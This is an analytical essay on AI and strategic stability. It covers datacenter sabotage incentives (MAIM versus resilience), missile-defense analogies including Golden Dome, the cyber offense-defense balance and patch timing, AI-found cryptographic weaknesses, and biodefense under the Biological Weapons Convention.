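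A state that can sabotage rivals at little risk to itself is also more likely to sabotage harmless projects by mistake. Suppose that one in ten of a rival's large AI projects would bring a decisive advantage if left alone, and that spies correctly flag 80 percent of these but wrongly flag 20 percent of the others. About 31 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous, and the rest would be harmless. In the table, 31 percent is enough to justify covert sabotage but far too low to justify a missile strike.

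An attacker may also underestimate how much it could lose through sabotage. If there is a 10 percent chance that the victim will trace the attack and retaliate, inflicting a loss of 60, K rises from 5 to 11 and the threshold more than doubles, to 0.37. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller calls the ability to identify attackers unequivocally desirable. It discourages attacks made on weak suspicion without threatening anyone who leaves the datacenters alone.

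Delaney's recommendations depend on whether the reader prefers MAIM or an American race for superintelligence. A reader who prefers MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out even the most capable states, because weaker security would let rivals see more and reduce their need for missiles. A reader who prefers the race should want hardened datacenters, training spread over many sites and a believable threat of severe retaliation.

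A company could try an intermediate level of security that keeps out criminals but not a great power's intelligence service. But it couldn't choose which great power got in, or make sure that the intruder slowed the program down without copying the model.

### Resilience and dispersal

Several RAND researchers recommend almost the reverse of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can absorb it and still function. The researchers want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, not to win the race or slow it down.

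Resilience reduces r for anyone thinking of attacking American AI. The military countermeasures reduce L for the United States, because a country that can cope with a rival's advanced AI has less to lose by coming second. If L falls from 100 to 50 in the original example, covert sabotage is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.33, and a missile strike is never worthwhile. The United States would then have less reason to attack China, even without an agreement between them. Another RAND analysis suggests that a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI might pull ahead later with even a modest advantage in resilience, and leaders who believed this would have less reason to panic.

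Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also gather as much intelligence as possible on the other's progress and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, each would strengthen its whole society against AI-related dangers, for example by protecting infrastructure, preparing for disasters, and dispersing and defending its AI facilities. Mazarr wants each state to remain able to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. This would restore the Cold War logic that he accuses MAIM of inverting.

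He admits that the promises alone would not achieve much, because the two governments trust each other too little. The rest of the plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If one country suddenly pulled ahead, the other could no longer keep up by investing, and it would find its promise not to attack hardest to keep just when the promise mattered most. He also recommends hiding parts of the AI infrastructure and learning as much as possible about the rival's, but these aims conflict, because if both countries hide theirs, each will know less about the other.

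Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." This tradeoff affects where datacenters are built. Under MAIM, they would be in remote places so that an attack would kill few people, but that also makes attacking them more tempting. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of putting valuable assets near civilians, which makes a threat to retaliate more believable because an attack on them would cause outrage.

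He also doubts that the United States could make itself vulnerable on purpose, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. The nuclear superpowers were vulnerable because missile defense was too difficult, not because they chose to be. But private companies may refuse to pay for resilience, since duplicate facilities and tighter security make them less efficient. A government that wants more protection has to pay for it or require it by law.

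Mueller thinks this trade-off is less severe than it looks. Most measures that protect AI facilities give their owner little ability to attack, so they need not frighten a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. If a state hardened its program while refusing inspections, they would take that as ample confirmation of hostile intentions.

Whether a protected datacenter looks defensive probably depends on what else its owner does. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its program, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, to keep decisive victory possible. They call this risky. A rival would have good reason to fear it, because the same defenses that protect a commercial service would protect a bid for dominance. A rival would have less to fear from an equally well-protected program whose owner published its results and accepted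 inspections.

### When each approach is safer

Vulnerable datacenters are most likely to restrain both sides while frontier training takes place at a few large sites, because each government can then find and disrupt the other's main project. Both sides must be vulnerable, since a state that can sabotage its rival without being sabotaged has no reason to slow down. Governments must also refrain from sabotaging slower, more open programs, or developers gain nothing by choosing them. Finally, the victim must be able to deter missile strikes, so that sabotage does not escalate that far.

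Protection is the better choice if sabotage can only delay a program, if intelligence is poor, or if many states could carry out an attack. It has to cover physical attack as well as intrusion. In the table, a very frightened government still has a reason to fire missiles if the datacenters have only cyber defense, but no attack is worthwhile if they are also dispersed. A believable threat of retaliation could substitute for dispersal. If it raised the cost of a missile strike from 60 to 100, the strike would never be worthwhile.

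Protecting the two leading programs could alarm other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose own AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' programs or stealing their best models. Under Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would stay roughly level, but that would not reassure Russia. Mueller's third approach, sharing technology and other benefits, may be the only one that helps with a country that can't compete.

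Moving from vulnerable to protected datacenters is itself dangerous, because dispersing an industry would take years and a rival could watch its chances of stopping the program shrink. In the table, a government that puts q at 0.8 can justify a missile strike before the datacenters are dispersed but not afterwards, so it has a reason to strike early. In Glenn Kent's calculations, the danger from missile defenses was similarly greatest when they were half built. The safest time to start dispersing datacenters is therefore while rivals still think a decisive advantage is unlikely, but companies see the least reason to pay for dispersal then.

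## AI cyber defense compared with missile defense

Protecting a datacenter can reassure a rival or alarm it, depending on what else the owner does. Missile defense raised the same problem during the Cold War. It only shoots down incoming warheads, but many strategists considered it destabilizing. Their reasoning is one way to judge AI that protects computer networks.

### How a shield can reward the side that strikes first

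Suppose that states A and B have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and A builds 100 interceptors to protect its cities, each of which stops one warhead. If B launches all its warheads, 900 get through, and A is hardly better off than it would be without a defense. But if A attacks first and destroys 920 of B's warheads, B has only 80 left to retaliate with, and the interceptors stop them all.

Eighty warheads could destroy a country's largest cities, so this example sets A's loss at 60 from 80 warheads and at 100 from either 900 or 1,000. If peace is worth 0, A's strike threshold is its loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first. Without the interceptors, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. With them, it is 0, so even a slight suspicion that B might attack makes striking first look better than waiting.

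To land 80 warheads after an attack by A, B now needs 180 to survive, because A's interceptors can stop 100. If only 8 percent of its force survives, B needs 2,250 warheads, which gives it a reason to build 1,250 more. B could avoid that expense by launching on warning, but it would risk starting a war over a false alarm. It could also hide its forces better. If half of its original 1,000 warheads survived, 400 would get past the interceptors, and A would gain little by striking first. Nationwide defense is therefore most destabilizing when the rival's forces are small or easy to destroy.

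Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, examined American plans for a defense against missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq. China then had only about 20 single-warhead missiles that could reach the United States, so a defense built for much weaker countries might have stopped them too. Glaser and Fetter expected Russia to worry mostly about the larger deployments that could follow. They also warned that Russia's response might make an accidental launch more likely, and that the defense probably wouldn't stop one.

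The conclusion changes if A puts its 100 interceptors around its missile silos. They can then save up to 100 of A's missiles from a first strike by B, but they can't protect A's cities from retaliation if A strikes first. This gives B more to fear from attacking without giving A anything to gain from it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 partly followed this logic. It banned nationwide defenses but let each superpower protect one missile field, along with its capital. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, which examines Israel's defenses and China's reaction to American ones, still recommends limited defense of particular sites because it is more stabilizing than defense of a whole country.

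### The supporters' case and Golden Dome

Supporters of missile defense doubt that staying vulnerable leads rivals to show restraint. Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, points out that China rapidly expanded its nuclear arsenal even though the United States kept its homeland defense small. She infers that China wants the weapons for its own purposes, such as coercing its neighbors and keeping the United States out of a war over Taiwan. She also argues that an incomplete defense can still be useful, because a government that threatened to fire a few missiles couldn't be confident that any would get through.

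The Chinese buildup is good evidence that American restraint doesn't guarantee Chinese restraint. It doesn't show that a larger American defense would be harmless, since a government that already has several reasons to build missiles may still respond to another reason. Ellis is right that 100 interceptors would weaken a threat to fire ten missiles. But they would work equally well against the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike, and the rival can't know which use the owner intends.

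Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the current test case for this argument. It would defend the United States against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, note that the order also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch. In the example above, that capability reduces the rival's 1,000 warheads to the 80 that the interceptors then have to stop.

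Nobody expects the system to work that well soon. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a defense like the one in the order would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. More than 60 percent of that, about $720 billion, would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Together they could engage only ten missiles at once, at $72 billion per missile, so a rival could overwhelm them by launching eleven at once. The interceptors would have to fly low enough to reach a rising missile within three to five minutes, and SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that each would last only five years.

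The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, replied that the budget office hadn't estimated the cost of the system he is building, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026). His objection is hard to assess because the design is secret.

Lamb and Grego argue that even an ineffective Golden Dome would be dangerous, because rivals plan for what it might become. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, so Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles. Lamb and Grego also expect that interceptors designed to hit missiles in their first minutes of flight would make crises faster and more automated. Glaser and Fetter had considered such interceptors the least troubling option if they were based on land or at sea. They must be near the launch site, so from land or sea they could cover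 North Korea without covering the interior of Russia or China, whereas interceptors in orbit pass over all three countries.

### What to ask of any defense

The example leads to a general rule. Suppose a defense reduces its owner's loss from striking first by a share f, and its loss from being struck first by a share s. The owner's strike threshold is then multiplied by

(1 − f) / (1 − s)

The threshold rises if s is larger than f and falls if f is larger than s. For A's city defense, f was 100 percent and s was 0.

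An analyst can therefore ask whether a defense works better against a weakened rival than against an intact one. This test covers only the owner's incentives, so the analyst should also ask whether the defense protects the owner's ability to retaliate or its freedom to attack. The rival has more reason to wait if the defense protects the owner's ability to retaliate, but more reason to fear an attack if it blocks the rival's own retaliation.

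Most cyber defense does well on the first question. A missile interceptor can stop only one warhead, but a patch, which corrects a fault in software, stops every attempt to use that fault. A patch therefore works as well against a rival's full cyber force as against what remains of that force after an attack.

Some other kinds of cyber defense resemble interceptors more closely. A team that investigates intrusions can handle only so many at a time, so a full attack might overwhelm it even if a weakened one would not. AI could make such teams much larger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said it could have acted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports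 that Hugging Face detected the intruders almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents. One quick detection doesn't show how these defenses would cope with a state attacking thousands of networks at once.

Cyber defense also tends to help the victim of a surprise attack more than the attacker. A state that plans to strike first can choose the day, disconnect sensitive systems and call in extra staff, so it relies less on its everyday defenses. Suppose a state would lose 40 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, and better cyber defense reduces those losses by 5 and 30. The probability of being attacked above which striking first minimizes its expected loss then rises from 40/100, or 0.4, to 35/70, or 0.5.

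### Nuclear command, power grids and AI models

Protecting nuclear command networks passes both parts of the test, because leaders who trust their communications can wait, and a rival has less to gain from attacking. It doesn't protect cities, so it doesn't make starting a war any safer. Each nuclear power should want the others to have this protection too, for the same reason that Schelling wanted the Soviet Union to have missile submarines.

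RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), includes a chapter on cyber offense and defense. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won*, the chapter warns that an AI system guarding a network is itself a target. An intruder who took over that system could gain control of the whole network. A commander may therefore be safer with simple, isolated equipment than with a sophisticated AI guard.

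Power grids are a closer parallel to cities. A state with a secure grid has less to fear from retaliation, which could in principle make it more willing to attack. In the last example, a grid defense that saved 20 whether the state struck first or second would lower its threshold from 40/100, or 0.4, to 20/80, or 0.25, because the same saving is a larger share of the smaller loss.

Between nuclear powers this effect almost disappears, because a secure grid doesn't stop missiles. If a state would lose 900 by striking first and 1,000 by being struck first, reducing both losses by 20 lowers its threshold for striking first only from 0.9 to about 0.898. The effect matters more for a weak country that relies on cyberattacks to deter a stronger neighbor. If the neighbor's grid became immune to them, the weak country would lose its main deterrent. Even then, few people would want hospitals and water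 plants left open to attack for the sake of deterrence.

The rule fits AI datacenters less well because they are neither retaliatory forces nor cities, and the fear they raise is mainly of preventive attack. Hardening them can be a reasonable response to threats of sabotage, but it could also protect a bid for dominance. The case is clearer for guarding the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into computers, because a thief who copied them would have a weapon that, unlike a stolen warhead, could be copied again.

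### When more searching helps the defender

Patching appears to be the safest form of cyber defense, but attackers can search for the same flaws that defenders are trying to fix. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides get better at searching. They considered "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't.

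In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds D and fixes them. The attacker is left on average with

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and two equally capable searchers, the result is as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

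At first, better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of them, further improvement helps the defender because fewer flaws remain that only the attacker has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps along a border that a large enough one can cover.

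Missile defense probably never reaches the second stage. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, then on average two of every ten missiles get through, or 200 of 1,000. Doubling the number of missiles and interceptors therefore doubles the damage. The ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to prevent this, and the interceptors would interfere with one another.

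The model's favorable outcome for cyber defense depends on software flaws running out. In the model, nobody adds new flaws, but real companies release new software every day, and AI helps them write more of it. The RAND report suggests that AI could help most by writing code with far fewer flaws, so that attackers have less to find. Whether AI-written code has fewer flaws will depend partly on whether companies take the time to check it.

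Researchers disagree about whether AI currently favors attackers or defenders. Caleb Withers, in a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AI had so far helped defenders but that future frontier models could favor attackers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that past cyberattacks fell short of strategic expectations largely because experts were scarce, a limit that AI is removing. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects openings for attackers in the short run and an advantage for defenders in the long run, a forecast similar to the model's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed nine existing arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and concluded that no single answer applies to the whole field.

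These judgments concern how easily attacks succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately left aside Jervis's other question, whether a state gains by attacking first. If cyberattacks became easier for everyone, the result would be expensive and unpleasant, but it might not give any government a reason to start a war.

### The race to install a fix

The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new.

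Suppose researchers using AI find a critical flaw in a programming language that most websites use. If news of the flaw leaks before the language's developers have written a fix, attackers can start looking for it while every site is still exposed, and site owners can do little except limit access. Even after the developers publish the fix, each site remains exposed until its staff install it, and AI could shorten the time attackers need to use the published fix to build a working attack.

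This would still be a fairly easy case for the defenders, because one project could write the fix and large sites have staff who could install it quickly. A water company with old control equipment may need months to install a fix.

AI companies have tried to give defenders more time by restricting access to their best tools. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. It planned to release the model widely but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports.

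The head start lasts only until others catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't limit it to trusted users. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to match the leading American cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Six months is enough time to patch a web server but not to replace a power grid's equipment.

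### Who gets the patch first

Suppose one state's AI finds 60 flaws in software that a rival state also uses. If the state publishes the fixes, both states become safer. If it secretly fixes only its own systems, it gains 60 ways into its rival's networks that the rival can't use against it. The AI and its discoveries are the same in both cases, and an outsider can't easily tell which choice the state has made. Keeping the fixes secret resembles combining nationwide missile defense with missiles accurate enough for a first strike, because it both protects the state and helps it attack.

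Governments have long kept some software flaws secret. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the Stuxnet worm used four zero days in Windows. One argument for secrecy is that a rival is unlikely to find the same flaw, and the research they cite tends to support this. AI could weaken the argument if similar tools find similar flaws. A government that hid a flaw in widely used software would then have to expect its rival to find it soon, so publishing the fix would look better even to a government that cared only about its own safety.

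Cryptography raises the same issue on a larger scale. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, working separately with unreleased models, they had both found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

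The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027. These "post-quantum" standards, which a US agency published to protect against future quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Three days earlier, eight large technology companies had backed the government's call to move faster in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

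A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method is harder to repair than a faulty program, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. If the weakness affects encryption rather than signatures, a spy agency that recorded messages before the replacement could still read them.

The public warning did better on the test for defenses than a secret repair would have. The new standards are public, so Russia and China can adopt them or develop equivalents. But the US government knew about the weaknesses before other countries did, and the companies haven't said how much earlier. A foreign government can't tell whether American intelligence agencies used that time only to protect American networks or also to read foreign messages, and it may well assume they did both.

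A government that wanted to reassure its rivals could share fixes with everyone at about the same time, especially fixes for nuclear command networks. The drawback is that its spies would lose some access, and good intelligence can also prevent false alarms. A rival might also refuse to install foreign software for fear of a backdoor. Open-source fixes would be easier to accept because the rival's engineers could read the code and rebuild it themselves.

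The length of the delay between one side getting protection and the other getting it matters more than whether both get it at the same time. If American operators of critical systems get a patch two weeks before Chinese ones, neither government's chances in a war change much, and patching early may prevent a disaster. If only one side is protected for a year, the other may begin to doubt that its military messages are secret or that its orders are authentic. In a crisis, a government with those doubts might give local commanders more authority to fire, even if nobody had broken into its networks.

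## AI biodefense and the difficulty of telling defense from attack

Biodefense is protection against outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. AI is improving several kinds of biodefense, and most of them pose no threat to anyone. A secret vaccine, however, could help a government attack as well as defend, because its own people would be protected from a disease while others remained vulnerable. Similarly, a government that fixes a software flaw only in its own systems can still use that flaw to attack others.

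### What AI adds to biodefense

Sequencing machines read the genetic code in a sample, so they can reveal a disease that nobody was looking for. By 2025, public health agencies were sequencing samples from sewage and international air travelers, although most routine monitoring still tested only for known diseases. AI can help pick out unfamiliar genetic material from the large amounts of data that sequencing produces.

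Companies that make custom DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Many did so voluntarily in 2025. That October, researchers from Microsoft and several other organizations reported that AI design software could disguise harmful proteins well enough to get past some screening programs. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

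Many newer vaccines use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design the mRNA in hours, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Design is no longer the slow part. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but American regulators authorized it only in December, after trials. AI could therefore save more time by choosing candidates that are more likely to pass trials than by speeding up design. Political decisions also affect vaccine development. In August 2025, the US health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

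Masks and clean air can protect people even when the disease is unknown. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, pointed out that people can't wear masks all the time and nobody could detect a biological attack quickly enough to tell them when to put one on. He saw more promise in buildings with filtered air, which protect people continuously, but their cost made them rare outside the military. Few ordinary buildings have such systems today, and AI does little to make them cheaper to install.

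Koblentz judged that attackers had a large advantage. Developing a new biodefense vaccine cost $300 million to $400 million and typically took eight to ten years, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three. AI could narrow that gap if it speeds up the defender's work more than the attacker's.

### Why most protection threatens nobody

Missile defense can be destabilizing because it may block the retaliation its owner would otherwise fear if it attacked. Biodefense rarely has this effect because nuclear powers deter one another with weapons that vaccines cannot stop. A country that protects its people from disease still has as much reason to fear retaliation if it starts a war.

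Most outbreaks don't come from a rival government. Chyba (2002) warned against treating biological threats like nuclear or chemical ones, which have no good equivalent to naturally occurring disease. Accidents are another source. Moront (2025) recounts how smallpox virus apparently traveled through an air duct from a laboratory to an office, where it infected a woman who later died. A third threat is small groups, which a government can't reliably deter by threatening another country. When one country protects itself against any of these, it tends to help others too, because outbreaks it contains don't spread abroad.

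Better detection may also keep a government from mistaking a natural outbreak for a deliberate attack, an error that Pilch and Pomper (2020) warn could lead to nuclear escalation. Sequencing could help show where a disease came from and so reduce unfounded suspicion of a rival. This helps only if the rival's scientists can examine the same evidence, since a frightened government has little reason to accept an accused government's account.

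Preparedness might also discourage attacks. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* suggests that early warning could deter attackers by denying them the effect they want. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. She argues that biodefense is generally weak, and that a policy built on it could encourage states and terrorists to seek bioweapons. She objects to relying on defenses that don't work yet, so her objection weakens as they improve.

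### The secret-immunization argument

The diseases that could cause the worst pandemics make poor weapons for a state. In Paxton's collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal explain that a government that released one on the other side of the world would probably infect its own citizens and leaders. Rivals know this, so they have little reason to believe a threat to release one. They also don't need to match a stockpile that its owner can't use without endangering its own people.

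A secret vaccine could make a biological attack worthwhile for a state that would otherwise suffer too much from the disease itself. Suppose an invasion would cause a state 50 units of harm, and the state could prevent it by releasing a disease first. If its own people have no protection, the disease would cause them 100 units of harm, so releasing it is never worthwhile. A secret vaccine that prevents 97 percent of that harm reduces it to 3 units. Attacking then looks better than waiting if the state thinks the chance of invasion is above 3/50, or 6 percent.

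Curran and Eyal doubt that this would often happen. If a disease would otherwise kill everyone, a vaccine that saved 97 percent would still leave 3 percent of the state's citizens and leaders dead, and many people in friendly countries would die too. They also doubt that a state could secretly develop a vaccine, be confident that it worked and give it to the whole population. American experience with anthrax vaccination supports this second doubt. According to Koblentz, the Defense Department spent more than $250 million over six years on an open program for its personnel, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million had completed the six shots.

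Curran and Eyal's argument is weaker for a government that faces something worse than losing 3 percent of its people, such as genocide, and it fails if the vaccine is nearly perfect. They conclude that better vaccines could make a catastrophic attack more likely. AI might help develop such vaccines sooner, but it wouldn't help a government hide a campaign to inject millions of people. A ruthless government could vaccinate only its leaders and soldiers, which would be easier to hide but would leave everyone else exposed.

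The attacker also has to consider retaliation. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the victim will trace the disease and inflict a further loss of 100, releasing the disease carries an expected loss of 53. This is more than the loss from the invasion, so releasing the disease is never worthwhile. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) say that one reason a state might want biological weapons is the belief that an attack would spare its own population. They recommend making attacks easier to trace, increasing openness and making penalties clearer.

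### Why general and shared protection is safer

According to Koblentz, a vaccine is effective against an attack only if the defender knows which disease is coming and whom to protect, has the right vaccine, and has time to give it. An attacker can meet these conditions in advance because it chooses the disease and the date. A secret vaccine against one disease is therefore much more useful to a state planning an attack than to one attacked by surprise, and this difference makes the defense destabilizing.

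Filtered air helps against diseases that nobody predicted, so it is at least as useful to the victim of a surprise attack as to the attacker. Curran and Eyal mention, however, that a rich country with clean indoor air, good protective equipment and strong hospitals might expect to suffer less than a poor rival. But that expectation is an unreliable basis for releasing a disease that spreads easily, and the rival can install the same equipment if it can afford it.

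Sharing a vaccine removes the advantage more directly, because the intended victims can use it too. It also makes immunization less alarming. In *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*, a letter from the Reagan years, the biologist George Wald recalled a warning by the Federation of American Scientists that if a nation immunized its population against some disease, others could take that as a sign it was about to attack. They would have less reason to think so if it had offered them the same vaccine.

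Erhard Geissler proposed an international program of this kind in 1992, in an article now online as *Vaccines for Peace* (2016). Scientists from developing countries and the former Soviet Union would have worked openly under the World Health Organization on vaccines against diseases that were both natural threats and possible weapons. In *The “Vaccines for Peace” Program* (2016), Oliver Thränert praised the aim but doubted that the plan would strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. Any such program teaches more people to work with dangerous diseases. A government can reduce that risk by sharing finished vaccines rather than laboratory techniques, but then other countries depend on it for supplies.

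### A treaty that permits defensive work

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. It doesn't prohibit research, and it lets states produce dangerous agents for protective or other peaceful purposes. Koblentz notes that the treaty doesn't define those purposes or include any way to verify that states are complying.

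The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons program. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from one of the program's facilities and killed 66 people, according to Moront. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments had no right to inspect the site, and the full size of the program became known only in the 1990s.

American biodefense work shows the same ambiguity. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that the Defense Department and the CIA had sponsored secret projects to build a small production plant, test bomblets of Soviet design and create a genetically engineered strain of anthrax. The agencies said the projects were legal and, plausibly, defensive, since a defender may need to know what an enemy can do. But Koblentz reports that the combination of projects and their secrecy raised doubts at home and abroad about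 the American commitment to the treaty. Two months before the Times report, the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement, saying it was too weak to catch cheats and so intrusive that it would put legitimate secrets at risk. American officials would probably have been suspicious of a rival that ran such projects in secret and rejected an inspection agreement.

Suspicions that a country is pursuing biological weapons are often wrong. In their introduction to Paxton's collection, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a study of the 44 countries suspected of doing so since 1915. Of these, 18 probably never had a program and three only considered one, so nearly half of the suspicions were mistaken or premature. A mistaken suspicion can still lead a government to start a real program, because governments have often justified their own weapons by citing an enemy's supposed ones. Malet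 (2012) describes this competition as a security dilemma less familiar than the nuclear one but perhaps as consequential.

### How AI design tools make intentions harder to read

Designing a vaccine and designing a weapon both require predicting how a disease affects the body, so AI tools that improve these predictions can serve either purpose. They also move more of the early work onto computers, where satellite images and site visits reveal nothing unusual. Koblentz wrote in 2004 that modern biotechnology had already made large plants and stockpiles unnecessary, which left inspectors with few signs that only a weapons program would produce.

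AI gives governments a new defensive reason to study attacks. A responsible government will want to know whether a model can design something dangerous, and it can't be sure without examining the designs or even making some of them. This work would resemble the American projects of 2001, and a rival that learned of it might not believe it was defensive.

In Paxton's collection, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that vague claims about AI's "emergent abilities" can be destabilizing by themselves. Governments that can't list the possible dangers may stop weighing probabilities and try to prevent the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. Some might treat a rival's language models as part of a weapons program. When London wrote this in 2024, tests had found that chatbots added little to information already on the internet. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put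 stricter safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. London's advice to test such claims rigorously before publicizing them is still sound, but better tests may now confirm some of the fears.

### What openness can do

Members of the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information on their biodefense research and disease outbreaks. Also in Paxton's collection, Clarisse Bertherat and colleagues at the UN's disarmament research institute write that 47 countries had never submitted a report by December 2023. Nobody regularly checks the submitted reports.

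Some countries have invited foreign experts to visit their laboratories. Germany opened its military microbiology institute to 20 experts in 2016, and Georgia let 19 experts and diplomats assess a laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work. The host chooses the visitors and what they see, so a visit can't prove that a country has no weapons program, but it can make a particular accusation less believable. Analysts can also study scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images without the host's permission. Bertherat and colleagues warn that the number of papers could overwhelm analysts, a problem that AI may ease.

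Even an honest government has reason to keep some of its biodefense work secret, because a full account of its vulnerabilities would help attackers. In 1970 the United States promised to conduct its defensive work as openly as possible but reserved the right to keep studies of its vulnerabilities secret. Openness also does not stop bad-faith accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity, and the UN Security Council rejected the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

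That dispute helped bring the convention's members back to talks on verification. Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), negotiators made progress in August 2026 on a body to review new science and technology. They still disagreed about when a state may refuse to export biological materials and expertise, and had five days of talks left to finish their report for a 2027 conference.

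### Wider access as a common danger

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon worries slightly more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about governments using biological weapons. Governments have to consider retaliation, treaties and the danger to their own people. But if advanced AI let anyone make and release a deadly, contagious disease, he thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Small groups have so far had trouble producing and delivering an agent in quantity, and Fearon fears that a disease that spreads by itself would remove that obstacle. He cites a 2025 review by Nicole Wheeler that found experts divided on whether AI can design such a disease.

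Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest like the one that led the United States and the Soviet Union to work against the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects cooperation to be harder this time because open access to biology brings enormous benefits and prohibited work is difficult to detect. Tristan Volpe therefore places biotechnology, like AI, in the dead zone for arms control. Lewis is more pessimistic, describing calls for an international agreement as "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026). The common interest would also weaken if a government thought it could hide its own attack behind a terrorist group.

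Lewis's objection is strongest against a treaty that limits what states may do with AI. Mandatory screening of DNA orders is less demanding, since a government that requires it gives up no military advantage and protects other countries even if they do nothing in return. But a determined buyer will look for a supplier that doesn't screen, even if most do. The United States and China therefore each gain when the other's suppliers screen, and each has a reason to help the other do it well.

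## Alignment and reliability as strategic capabilities

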